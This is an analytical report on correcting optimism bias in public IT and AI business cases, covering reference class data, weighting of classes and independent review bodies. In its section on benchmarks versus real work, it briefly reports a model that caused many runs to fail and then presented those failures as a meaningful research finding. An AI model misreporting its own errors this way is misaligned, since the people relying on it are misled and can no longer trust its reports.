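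The final adjustment also depends heavily on judgment. In the framework's worked example, managing the risks reduces the cut in benefits from 54% to 7%, and the addition to costs from 200% to 28.6%. Applying the starting values to the invented agency's original forecast would give benefits of £39 million and costs of £105 million, a ratio of about 0.4. The reduced values would give £79 million and £54 million, a ratio of about 1.5. The project changes from a clear failure to a good investment because somebody judges that the team has dealt with about six sevenths of its risks.

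### The agency's forecast, corrected

In 2020, Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that holds Flyvbjerg's database, updated the transport ministry's uplifts with a larger body of data. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* includes cost data for 5,303 IT projects and benefit data for 211.

| IT projects, compared with the final business case | Average | Median | Level that 80% of projects stayed within |
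|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 42% over | On budget | 50% over |
| Duration | 28% over | On time | 58% over |
| Cashable benefits | 21% short | As forecast | 85% short |

The averages exclude the highest and lowest 5% of results. The classes also account for how early the estimate is made. At the strategic outline stage, the uplift that gives 80% certainty on IT costs is 111% instead of 50%, though the median is still zero.

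Whichever correction the agency uses, it should start from the original ratio of 1.9, because these records compare approved forecasts with actual results. The later ratio of 0.7 already allows for smaller staff savings and fraud recoveries, so cutting its benefits again would count the same errors twice. The table applies each cost correction only to the £30 million for building the system, because the data exclude running costs.

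| Correction | Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £85m | £45m | 1.9 |
| McKinsey's 39% benefit shortfall, median cost ratio of 1.0 | £52m | £45m | 1.15 |
| McKinsey's 39% benefit shortfall, public-sector mean cost ratio of 2.1 | £52m | £78m | 0.66 |
| Oxford Global Projects' averages for both | £67m | £58m | 1.17 |

The project would be worth going ahead with at a ratio of 1.15 but not at 0.66. The benefits are the same in both, so the ratios differ only because one uses the mean cost ratio and the other uses the median.

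With benefits of £52 million, the project breaks even if the system costs about £37 million to build, a cost ratio of 1.2. At least half of IT projects stay within that ratio, so the agency would probably at least break even. But if a hundred such projects followed the public-sector average, the government would spend £7.8 billion to gain £5.2 billion. Most of the projects could still be worthwhile, because a few very large overruns would account for the loss.

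In the data that Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected, 11% of projects cost more than double their estimates. Without those projects, the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost would probably be about 1.0 instead of 1.8, and an agency would hardly need an uplift. But an agency can't be sure that its own project will avoid such an overrun, so it has to include those projects when it calculates the uplift.

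Oxford Global Projects recommends its trimmed averages for economic appraisal because a few extreme projects would otherwise produce huge uplifts. Trimming makes the average more stable but excludes some of the overruns that governments have to pay for. Two years earlier, Flyvbjerg and Budzier warned against leaving extreme projects out of a reference class, arguing that such overruns usually come from several ordinary problems at once rather than from freak events. The trimmed average is therefore a reasonable low estimate of the mean, and a finance ministry that used it for every project should expect to run short of money.

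The two corrections in the 1.15 and 0.66 calculations come from different datasets. The 39% comes almost entirely from private companies and the 2.1 from public bodies, and nobody has shown that the same projects had both results. This matters less for a government with many projects, because its total benefits and total costs don't depend on which projects went wrong. It matters more for a single agency, because if the projects that overspend are also the ones that deliver little, there are fewer bad projects but they are worse.

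At least half of the 211 IT projects delivered all their forecast benefits, while a fifth delivered 15% or less, so the average shortfall of 39% is probably not a typical result. If the agency's project belongs to this class, it has roughly a one in five chance of benefits below £13 million. Cutting every forecast by the average shortfall corrects for such failures across a large portfolio, but the agency also needs to know that its own system might achieve almost nothing.

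None of the agency's earlier checks corrected the £30 million cost forecast, so we can add that correction to them. Multiplying the forecast by 2.1, the mean ratio of actual to forecast cost for public-sector projects, raises total costs from £61.4 million to £94.4 million and lowers the benefit-cost ratio from 0.7 to about 0.5.

### Does the method make forecasts more accurate?

Oxford Global Projects also reviewed studies of reference class forecasting and concluded that it is more accurate than conventional methods, particularly early in a project. The consultancy has an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers did most of the studies.

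One of the clearest tests used 420 building projects in Turkey. Bayram and Al-Jibouri calculated uplifts from three quarters of the projects and found that they improved the cost forecasts for the remaining quarter. This is a fair test because the remaining projects were not used to calculate the uplifts. The method did best with estimates made before the design was complete. For later estimates, other methods, including simple regression, did better.

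Batselier and Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, on 56 construction projects. The first simulates a project thousands of times with random values for each uncertain task. The second updates the forecast from the money spent and the work finished so far. The researchers tried four reference classes, from a broad sector to projects by the same company, and measured the average percentage error, ignoring whether a forecast was too high or too low. Reference class forecasting with projects by the same company gave the most accurate cost forecasts of any method tested. Its advantage over earned value management is impressive because that method uses information from the project itself once work begins.

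Two studies of British offshore wind farms, with nine and ten projects, found that correcting forecasts with the record of similar projects made a project more likely to finish on time and on budget. The first recommended increasing the budget by 15% and the schedule by 30%. A larger budget is always easier to stay within, so finishing within it doesn't show that the forecast was closer to the real cost.

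Other studies found limits to reference class forecasting. Walczak and Majchrzak tried the method on 65 projects at a chemical company and concluded that it suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. In Saudi Arabia, a model that predicted overruns from their causes in similar projects was more accurate than reference class forecasting. On a sample of Australian road projects, combining the method with a conventional contingency improved on the contingency alone. The combination was still less accurate than asking a team to estimate the risk in each part of the project using past data, although the two approaches were tested on very different samples.

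These results suggest that the record of similar projects is most useful early, when the team knows little about its own project, and that later forecasts should combine that record with details of the work. Oxford Global Projects recommends the same approach.

None of the tests in its summary concerns IT projects, and none checks whether correcting a forecast of benefits makes it more accurate. The case for using the method on an automated decision system therefore rests on evidence from construction and on the general finding that people neglect past statistics. A government could run the missing test by copying the Turkish design. It would first need to measure the benefits of its finished IT projects, then calculate a correction from three quarters of the projects and apply it to the forecasts for the rest.

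### Small or mismatched classes

Narrowing the class quickly reduces the number of projects in it. Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider 20 to 30 projects enough to get started, and Oxford Global Projects treats fewer than 20 as too few. But with 20 projects, the uplift for 80% certainty depends on the size of the four or five largest overruns. If extreme overruns are as common as they are in IT, a different 20 projects could give a very different uplift.

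The choice of class can also change the result. The 171 British IT projects in the 2020 data had an average cost overrun of 9%, compared with 42% for the international class that includes them. With a 21% cut in benefits, the agency's ratio is 1.4 using the British cost figure and 1.17 using the international one. British projects looked much worse on time, however, taking 78% longer than planned on average, although only 36 had data. A team that wants approval will be tempted to use the British record for cost and the international one for time.

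Supporters of the method reply that any data is better than none, and that statistical tests can show whether two groups of projects differ enough to be treated separately. But these tests can miss real differences when samples are small. Oxford Global Projects found no significant difference in benefits between British and foreign railways, but it had only 14 British ones, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. That result doesn't show that the two groups are alike. The agency should calculate its ratio with each class it could reasonably defend, and publish all the results.

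### The special project

Teams often argue, sometimes rightly, that their project is better prepared than the projects it is compared with. Flyvbjerg accepts a smaller uplift if there is evidence that the team estimates costs significantly better than its predecessors did, and a larger one if it estimates them worse. HM Treasury similarly asks for clear, independently verified evidence before officials reduce an adjustment.

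But most of this evidence consists of plans. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million infrastructure project starts with a 66% adjustment for optimism. Its team identifies a £30 million risk and spends £10 million to prevent it, so the adjustment falls from £66 million to £36 million. This reduction is justified if the risk was worth £30 million and the measure prevents it. But the team estimates both the size of the risk and the effect of the measure, so its estimates can reintroduce the optimism that the adjustment was meant to correct.

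In Edinburgh, the tram's managers relied on a procurement strategy meant to reduce their risk. The strategy was untested when they completed the final business case, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier judged it optimistic in hindsight. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* sensibly advises that some uplift from the record of other projects is still necessary even when a team has identified its risks well. Public IT projects whose staff called them unique were three times as likely to be cost outliers. An agency that claims to be special should at least show that earlier teams who made the same claim did better than other projects of the same kind.

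### Uplifts that become spending targets

If an agency asks for £30 million and receives £63 million, its supplier may find a way to spend all of it. Flyvbjerg acknowledges this risk and recommends tight contracts and firm cost control. Keeping the extra money away from the project addresses the risk more fully. The Green Book says officials should typically not give the contingency to the project team, because the government insures itself. The organisation instead uses the contingency figure to decide how much to hold in reserve.

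A project needs more than one cost figure. Flyvbjerg and Budzier separate the questions of whether a project is worth doing, whether the funder can afford it and what target to give the team. Each question can call for a different level of certainty. The agency could use the mean of £63 million to decide whether the system is worth building, and still give the team a target of £30 million, which about half of projects meet.

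The usual 80% level would be misleading for judging whether the agency can afford the project. In the IT class, that level adds 50% to the forecast, so the agency would plan for £45 million. That is £18 million less than the public-sector mean, even though an 80% level sounds cautious. If the agency can't survive a much larger overrun, it needs an agreement with the finance ministry about who will pay for it or when to stop the project.

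### The shortage of benefits data

The cost uplifts draw on 5,303 IT projects, but the benefit uplifts draw on 211, of which 16 are British. All the benefits in the class are cashable, so it can't be used to correct forecasts of better decisions or of staff time that an agency redeploys. Organisations that measure their benefits may also manage their projects better than those that don't, in which case the true shortfall is larger. The data are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. The *Peer review of optimism bias research report* could not replicate the 2020 update's analysis for that reason.

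The evidence on costs is much better than the evidence on benefits, but correcting only the costs assumes a benefit shortfall of zero, which has even less support than 21% or 39%. The agency would do better to apply a range of shortfalls and see whether the decision changes. At the median cost, the project still breaks even with a benefit shortfall of 47%, but at the public-sector mean cost, it breaks even only if the shortfall is no more than 8%. The agency can therefore see that the project depends on avoiding a large cost overrun without knowing the exact shortfall.

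## Whether the record of IT projects applies to AI

The records behind these corrections predate ChatGPT. Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied projects finished between 2002 and 2014, and Oxford Global Projects published its figures in 2020. If the invented agency plans to decide claims with a language model, its team can object that the cost ratio of 2.1 comes from projects that used a different technology.

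### One project, several classes

The agency's system is a public-sector IT project, a software purchase, an automated decision system and an AI deployment, and each of these classes has a different record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the data alone can't settle which rate applies. A life insurer has the same difficulty with a smoker who runs marathons. Smokers die earlier than average and marathon runners later, and the insurer may have records on very few people who do both.

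Narrowing the reference class to the projects most similar to the agency's, those that use language models to decide welfare claims in the same country, may leave no finished projects for comparison. The agency still has to judge which features of a project affect the gap between forecast and result. Using a language model matters here only if AI projects miss their forecasts by a different amount from other IT projects.

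### The case against the old record

AI has improved faster than almost anyone expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. A business case written in 2025 around that year's models would probably have understated what the system could do by the time it launched.

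An agency can also buy a general model instead of building one. The supplier has already paid for the most difficult component, and other customers have found many of its faults. If large overruns spread through components that depend on each other, using a component that already works should remove some of the risk. Buying may also shorten the project. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's public-sector data, the average cost risk rose by 4.2 percentage points with each extra year. At that rate, cutting a project from three years to one would lower the risk by about 8 points, though long projects may overrun partly because they are harder.

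Software is also cheaper to write, but this makes the old cost ratios misleading only if forecasters fail to allow for it. Suppose programming makes up £12 million of the agency's £30 million building cost, and AI tools halve the programming cost. The system should then cost £24 million. If the team has already forecast £24 million, a cost ratio of 2.1 still gives an actual cost of about £50 million.

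The best argument for treating AI differently may be that the system can improve after approval. Suppose it decides 60% of claims for two years, and a better model then raises this to 80%. If officers still spend five minutes checking each decision, the annual saving rises from £7.5 million to £10 million, and the five-year total from £37.5 million to £45 million. Most of the available data on benefits come from a project's first year, so they would not include this gain. The agency would have to test the new model on its own claims first, because a model that is better overall can still be worse at one type of claim.

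### Capability, adoption and public gain

Forecasts about AI can cover what a model can do, how fast organisations adopt it, or what the public gains, and the three are easy to confuse. Todd's results show that forecasters did not make the same error in all three. The table's capability forecast is Todd's own, which was more optimistic than most, while its forecasts of adoption and public gains are what most forecasters expected.

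| Forecast | Expected | Actual | The agency's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | The share of claims the system can decide correctly |
| Adoption | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | The number of claims it decides in its second year |
| Public gain | No large effect on GDP or employment yet | None so far | Quicker and more accurate payments, or lower spending |

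Forecasters greatly underestimated capability and slightly underestimated adoption, but their low expectations for the wider economy have held up so far. Surprising progress on tests is therefore a poor reason to raise a forecast of savings by the same proportion. The last row doesn't rule out gains at a single agency, because GDP is too broad a measure to show whether one agency's system works.

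Suppose a new model can decide 90% of the agency's claims, up from 60%. The annual saving could rise from £7.5 million to £11.25 million. But if the agency has usable electronic records for only 60% of claims, the saving stays at £7.5 million. The system can decide only as many claims as the model can handle, the data can support and the law allows. When data or law is the tightest limit, a better model increases the saving only if it loosens that limit, for instance by reading scanned forms that older software could not.

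### Benchmarks and real work

Even a forecast of capability can be too high if it relies on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and the researchers marked the results against the requirements they would set for an employee.

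The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for changes, so the score doesn't mean they could save 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and somebody who knew the subject had to notice the mistake.

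In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the work tasks. An agency that compared the two only by benchmark could not have known which was better for its purposes.

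The same gap existed before language models. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic that did well in internal tests and far worse in hospitals.

Epoch's tasks are harder to define than most benefit claims. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at those that required judgment, so they may handle a simple claim well and a disputed disability claim badly. Savings can also arrive suddenly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An agency that saved nothing with last year's model could therefore underestimate the savings from the next one.

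### The case for the old record

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials. A benefits agency has to connect the model to old databases, establish that it has legal authority, hear appeals and reorganise its staff. Agencies had to do all of this for older IT projects too. Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that the benefits must be small, because institutions can remove some of these obstacles. But the agency would have to include the work of removing them in its costs.

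In *Governing AI in a fast changing world* (2026), Yvonne Gallagher, who leads the National Audit Office's digital insights team, describes similar problems in British government. She warns that many organisations still have outdated systems and fragmented, low-quality data. Using AI with personal data requires better data and security, which can make a project more complex and expensive. She adds that complexity and risk increase significantly between a pilot and a full rollout.

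Governments have not reliably avoided overruns by buying standard software. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's public-sector data, about a quarter of standard software projects went more than 25% over budget, compared with 18% of bespoke software projects. This is possibly because a standard package becomes expensive once an agency alters it to fit its own rules. Staff can adapt a language model partly by giving it written instructions, so this result may not fully apply to AI.

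A purchase also moves some of the risk from building costs to running costs, which the project data don't include. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee lists dependence on a few large technology suppliers among the barriers to digital government. If the invented agency's supplier doubled the £3 million annual charge after two years, the agency would pay an extra £9 million over the remaining three, equal to a 30% overrun on the £30 million cost of building the system.

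Earlier changes in technology did not noticeably improve IT forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of cost overruns between 2002 and 2014, although organisations began using cloud computing and smartphones during those years. AI could still be different because, unlike cloud computing, it can write software.

Teams have often believed that new technology made their project an exception. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg calls the tendency to see one's own project as singular "uniqueness bias", and attributes it partly to non-standard technology. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) suggests that managers with this bias learn less from earlier projects, which may be why public IT projects that staff called unique were so often cost outliers. Some of these projects may also really have been unusual,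 and therefore harder. Either way, a project's novelty is a poor reason to make a smaller correction for optimism in its forecast.

The case for applying the record of past IT projects to AI is stronger for costs and adoption than for capability. A team with good evidence that a new model can handle more claims should raise its forecast of the number of claims handled. It should still reduce its forecast of total benefits to account for past over-optimism, because most of the other causes remain.

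### Four candidate classes

The best evidence would be a set of finished government AI projects with both forecast and actual benefits, but nobody seems to have published one. The largest source is the US federal government's inventory of its AI uses, which *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) describes as close to a census because agencies have to report whatever AI they use. The inventory also records whether an agency developed or acquired each system, so researchers could compare the two kinds.

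But the inventory contains descriptions of benefits, not measurements, so an agency can report that a system saves time without having measured the time saved. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) searched 2,821 answers about benefits from 2025 for keywords and found terms related to efficiency in 44.7%, accuracy or consistency in 15.0%, and equity or fairness in 0.5%. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports that independent audits have found substantial underreporting, and that agencies categorise their systems inconsistently.

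Collections of cases sometimes report results without the forecasts. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) has a table of federal systems with columns for results and risks, but none for what agencies had expected. According to the table, the US Postal Service can now find a lost parcel in two hours instead of several days. This is a large improvement, but without the forecast, readers can't tell whether it was as large as the agency expected.

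*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) compares the output of two Brazilian government units before and after they adopted AI. One unit used the time it saved to clear its backlog, and both still needed qualified staff to review the AI's work. The study covers only two units, and neither had a forecast to compare with its results, so it is not enough to correct forecasts made elsewhere.

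The agency therefore has to choose among imperfect classes. The purchased software in the table is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which organisations usually buy as a package to run their finances, stock and staffing.

| Class | Size | Similarity to the agency's project | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public IT | 2,759 projects | Similar databases, procurement and budget rules, but older technology | Forecast and actual costs, few benefits, no cancelled projects |
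| Purchased software | 1,612 ERP projects | Similar work to connect a bought product, but less law and fewer appeals | The same |
| Earlier automated decisions | A handful of well-documented cases | Closest on law, appeals and false positives | Detailed, but mostly from scandals |
| Recent AI deployments | More than 2,000 US federal uses | Closest on technology | Claimed benefits, seldom measured |

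Public IT projects are the best starting point for estimating costs, and purchased software is a reasonable second reference class if the agency is buying most of its system. Earlier systems that automated decisions are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for calculating an average. Researchers and journalists write about failures like Robodebt far more often than about systems that work, so an average of the famous cases would be much too pessimistic.

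### Weighting two classes

An agency that can't choose between two classes can use both. If w is the weight on public IT, which had a mean cost ratio of 2.1, and the rest goes to ERP, which had a mean of 1.3, then:

expected cost ratio = w × 2.1 + (1 − w) × 1.3

The table applies this to the £30 million cost of building the system, then adds £15 million of running costs. For benefits it uses £67 million, which is the original forecast after Oxford Global Projects' 21% cut.

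| Weight on public IT | Cost ratio | Total costs | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | £78m | 0.86 |
| 75% | 1.9 | £72m | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.7 | £66m | 1.02 |
| 25% | 1.5 | £60m | 1.12 |
| 0% | 1.3 | £54m | 1.24 |

The project breaks even with a weight of about 55% on public IT, so whether it looks worthwhile depends on the weight chosen. The agency could defensibly base the weight on the budget. If £6 million of the £30 million pays for the bought product and £24 million for cleaning data and connecting old systems, it could put 80% on public IT, and the ratio would be about 0.9. The agency should settle the weight before calculating the result, because a team that sees this table first will be tempted to choose 50%.

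This method works for averages and probabilities, but not for the uplift at 80% certainty. To find that uplift, the agency has to combine the weighted projects from both classes and read the 80% level from the combined list. The two classes also overlap, because some ERP projects are public.

A similar calculation can include AI projects as they finish. A standard statistical rule gives a small new class of n projects a weight of n ÷ (n + k) and gives the rest to the broader record. Here k is the variance between projects within a class, divided by the variance between the averages of different classes. Suppose the share of forecast benefits that projects deliver has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points within a class and 10 points between class averages, so that k is 2,500 ÷ 100, or 25. Suppose also that finished AI projects delivered 110% of their forecast benefits on average, compared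 with 79% for IT as a whole.

| Finished AI projects | Weight on them | Expected share of forecast benefits | The agency's benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79% | £67m |
| 5 | 17% | 84% | £72m |
| 25 | 50% | 95% | £80m |
| 100 | 80% | 104% | £88m |

Good results from five AI projects should only slightly raise a forecast based on earlier IT projects. With results from a hundred, the forecast would depend almost entirely on the AI projects. This assumes the projects are a fair sample, which they may not be, because agencies are more likely to publish their successes.

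The rule doesn't work for costs, because IT overruns have such a fat tail that Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not define a variance. A simpler check is to calculate how likely a run of good results would be if AI projects were as risky as other IT projects. About 11% of IT projects cost more than double their estimates. At that rate, there would be a 56% chance that five AI projects in a row all avoided such an overrun. The chance for 25 in a row would be about 5%, so a run that long would give the agency a reason to expect fewer large overruns from AI.

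## Having the forecast checked by an independent body

The hypothetical agency's benefit-cost ratio ranges from 0.86 to 1.24 depending on how it weights two reference classes, and its team chooses the weights. An outside reviewer has less reason than that team to want the project approved. Governments have set up several kinds of reviewer, with different powers.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | When it acts | What it sees | Can it stop a project? | Does it publish? |
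|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for Budget Responsibility (Britain) | Finance minister, with a parliamentary committee's consent | Before each Budget | Draft estimates and the models behind them | No, but it can leave the saving out of the official forecast | Yes |
| State IT council (Denmark) | Government | Before the main spending, then every six months | Business case, plans, meetings with managers | No | Ratings and reasons |
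| Advisory council on IT assessment (Netherlands) | Government | Before or during a project | Documents and interviews | No | Its advice |
| TechStat reviews (United States) | The president's budget office or the agency | When a project looks troubled | Cost, schedule and performance data | Yes, if the officials in the meeting agree | Seldom |
| Gateway reviews (Britain) | Central government or the department | Before each approval | Documents and interviews over a few days | No | Seldom |

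### Savings that need a certificate

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced Britain's official forecasts of the public finances since 2010. Before each Budget, the government sends it draft estimates of what new tax and welfare measures will cost or raise. The OBR's *Autumn Budget 2017 policy measures* (2017) describes how its staff question the government's experts and suggest changes, sometimes over several rounds. The OBR then states publicly whether it considers each final estimate "reasonable and central", meaning as likely to be too low as too high. If it disagrees with an estimate, it can put its own figure in the forecast. Ministers can still announce the measure, but they can't count the rejected saving in the official forecast.

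Johal and Sousa (2016) report in *Anti-avoidance costings* that the OBR had not yet needed to replace a published estimate with its own. This could mean that the OBR is too lenient, or that the government revises its estimates to satisfy the OBR before publication. In 2026 the OBR asked for more information about, or changes to, many of the drafts it received. To measure the effect of certification, a researcher would need each first draft, the certified figure and the result.

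The OBR also leaves out goals that the government has not yet decided how to achieve, so it would exclude the £45 billion estimate for digitisation.

Johal and Sousa checked 59 measures from 2010 to 2015 that targeted tax avoidance, evasion, fraud and error. Most raised within £50 million a year of the original estimate. The table shows some of the largest measures and some of those that missed their estimates by the most.

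| Measure | Original estimate | Later estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxing British residents' money in Swiss banks | £5.3bn | £1.4bn by early 2016 | −74% |
| Hiring a contractor to check tax credit claims | £1.1bn | £0.4bn | −64% |
| Using payroll data to correct tax credits | £750m | £450m | −40% |
| Taxing pay that employers route through trusts | £3.8bn | £3.9bn | +3% |
| Taxing homes that people own through companies | £270m | £900m | +233% |

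Johal and Sousa found no systematic bias in the overall amounts, although more measures fell short than did better than expected. But if a government had already spent the £5.3 billion, dozens of small measures coming in on target would be little help. Nobody had reliable figures for how much British residents kept in Swiss banks, and the OBR later rated the estimate's uncertainty "very high" for data, modelling and behaviour. A certificate means that an estimate is a fair midpoint, which doesn't imply that it will probably be close.

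The two tax credit measures most resemble the invented agency's forecast. The contractor started five months late, was then held up by IT problems, and at first handled only about a quarter of the expected cases. The payroll data affected fewer cases than expected, partly because errors had fallen before officials began using it.

Savings also tended to arrive late. The share expected in the first two years fell from 54% of the total in the original estimates to 44% in the revised ones. The OBR responded by asking for detailed delivery plans before certifying measures that depend on new staff or processes.

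Most of these evaluations did not estimate what would have happened without the measure, and many relied on the judgment of officials at the tax authority, whose estimates the OBR was checking. Some of the later figures were still partly forecasts.

The OBR's *Evaluation of HMRC anti-avoidance and operational measures* examined 19 more measures, most of which the OBR chose because it knew the estimates had been wrong. Of the more than 80 measures the OBR had evaluated by then, about as many beat their estimates as fell short, but among those with the largest expected yields, more fell short than beat them. The OBR looked for a shared cause, found a different explanation for each, and concluded that no simple adjustment would remove the bias.

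Selection may explain this better than any shared mistake, because the largest estimates can be too high for many different reasons. Shrinkage could then help even if nobody knows why each estimate is too high.

### Checking the total as well as the parts

In October 2025, the OBR's *Estimating the yield from tax compliance policies* described a new check on the combined effect of many measures. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe in theory and the tax the government collects. Measures announced since March 2023 should together reduce it by 0.4 percentage points by 2029–30, but the gap has been flat since 2017–18. The OBR concluded that the reduction looked harder to achieve than it had in March 2025.

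The same work found that only about 12% of the money from recent debt collection measures reduces the tax gap. The government would have received the rest anyway, but later. A finance ministry could run a similar check on automation by adding up the staff savings in every agency's business case and comparing the total with the planned pay bill.

A government can still rely on certified savings that are mostly in the future. The forecast in the OBR's *Welfare trends report* (2026) includes £3.2 billion of savings in 2030–31 from Targeted Case Review, the programme that checks existing Universal Credit claims. That is £3 billion more than the programme's effect in 2024–25. The National Audit Office calculated that by March 2025 the programme had produced 4% of the £13.6 billion the department expects by March 2030. The OBR acknowledges that returns may diminish as less fraud remains to be found.

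The OBR has also erred towards pessimism. It used to assume that claimants' underlying tendency to commit fraud would rise by 5% a year. In June 2026 it decided to drop that assumption, because the earlier rise had been concentrated among people who first claimed during the pandemic. The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year (*Forecast evaluation report*, 2026). A similar duty would be useful for people who review IT projects.

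### Denmark's IT council

The OBR examines tax and welfare measures, so it would not normally review a single agency's IT project. Denmark's state IT council, Statens It-råd, has reviewed such projects since 2011. Most of its 14 members in 2024 were senior managers at companies or public bodies outside central government. According to Statens It-råd's *Statusrapport 2024* (2024), an agency submits its plans during the analysis phase, meets the council and receives a letter of recommendations within 10 to 15 days. Once the main work starts, the agency reports every six months and the council rates the project green, yellow or red.

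*Statslig it-styring i Danmark* (2025) reports that the Danish government has raised the threshold for review from 15 million to 50 million kroner, or roughly £6 million. The invented agency's £30 million system would still be well above the threshold, but in Britain it might never be reviewed outside its own department.

The council's best figures on results come from Statens It-råd's *Statens it-projekter* (2018), which covers 56 finished or closed projects. It counts a project as late if it finished more than three months after the planned date, and as over budget if it cost over 10% more than planned.

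| Result | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within time and budget | 26 | 46% |
| Late but within budget | 13 | 23% |
| Late and over budget | 10 | 18% |
| Closed early | 7 | 13% |

Of the 49 projects that agencies completed, 80% stayed within 10% of their budgets, which looks good next to the international record. The council had reviewed all of these projects, so the figures don't show how much of the result is due to review and how much to other differences between Denmark and the rest of the world.

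Six of the seven early closures came before the agency had completed a procurement, when stopping is still cheap. The published figures don't show whether the council's advice led to those closures, but if it did, they may be its most valuable achievement.

The agencies reported that they had followed 76% of the council's recommendations, rejected 6% and were still working on most of the others. That is a high rate for non-binding advice, but it does not show whether the advice improved anything, and an agency can formally follow a recommendation without changing much. Rigsrevisionen also found that two of the tax ministry's IT projects still failed to meet the state's rules because the ministry had not followed up on them properly.

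In June 2024, the finance minister told a parliamentary committee that the state had become better at carrying out IT projects (Finansministeriet, *Samråd om bedre udbud af offentlige it-projekter*, 2024). The minister relied on an assessment by Statens It-råd, the state's IT council. The council may be right, but it exists to bring about that improvement, and in its *Statusrapport 2023* (2023) it still complained that too many projects missed their planned time and cost.

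### Green lights for projects that save nothing

A project can pass every check on schedule and cost and still miss its expected benefits. A Danish project to put upper-secondary school exams online finished on time and 14% under budget, but the price of printing had fallen so far that the expected saving on paper exams was no longer possible.

Many of the council's recommendations in 2018 concerned unclear benefits and goals, but few dealt with the business case and its estimates. Under the criteria in Statens It-råd's *Bilagsrapport til statusrapport it-projekter 2. halvår 2024*, a project's financial benefits are rated green if the agency expects them to reach at least 95% of the baseline, which is the plan the council has agreed to measure against. A project can therefore stay green because its managers remain optimistic. Years after the council began its reviews, auditors still found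 that ministries could rarely document the basis for their forecast benefits.

Agencies can also get a new baseline for a project with a red light, either after a meeting with the council or when parliament's Finance Committee approves more money. In 2018 a public database of court judgments had a red light because it was 30 months behind schedule and about 50% over budget. The council expected to replan it once the courts agency signed a new contract. Four projects received new baselines in the second half of 2024.

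A new baseline is reasonable for managing the remaining work, since staff need a target they can meet, but it can't be used to judge the original forecast. Statens It-råd's *Statusrapportering for statslige it-projekter* (2025) reports that red lights fell from seven to three between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Without the first baseline for every project, readers can't tell how much of that fall was real progress.

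The United States publishes ratings of its major IT investments on the Federal IT Dashboard, but each agency's own chief information officer supplies the risk rating. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, independently assessed the risk of 95 investments. It found more risk than the official rating in 60 cases, less in 13 and the same in 22. Random differences would have been about equally common in each direction. According to Federal News Network's *OMB to refresh the Federal IT Dashboard* (2026), the federal chief information officer considers updating the dashboard costly and burdensome and plans to change the process.

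TechStat reviews, which began in 2010, go further than ratings because officials meet to examine a troubled project and can cut it back or end it. The president's budget office credited the reviews with almost $4 billion in savings over the lifetimes of the projects. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that it could not validate this figure, because the budget office had not shown that it had checked the results. Cancelling a $100 million project saves $100 million only if the project would have been worthless and nobody has to build a replacement.

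Auditors also estimate the benefits of their own work. The National Audit Office puts the financial impact of its work in 2024 at £5.3 billion, or about £53 for each pound it cost. The figure includes improvements to services as well as lower spending, and it depends on how much departments would have improved without an audit.

In the Netherlands, the advisory council on IT assessment (Adviescollege ICT-toetsing) publishes its advice, so members of parliament can ask a minister why a project went ahead despite a warning. A British gateway report normally goes to the senior responsible owner, who is also accountable for the business case. Confidentiality may encourage staff to admit problems, but it makes the advice easier to ignore. One compromise would be to keep the interviews private and publish the reviewers' recommendations with the department's reply.

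### Why nobody knows how well review works

Reviewers concentrate on large and difficult projects, so comparing reviewed projects with unreviewed ones can make good reviews look harmful. For example, if review cuts the share of large projects that badly overrun from 40% to 20%, but only 10% of small, unreviewed projects badly overrun, the reviewed projects still do so twice as often. In Denmark in late 2024, projects with red or yellow lights had an average expected cost of about 824 million kroner, compared with 138 million for those with green lights.

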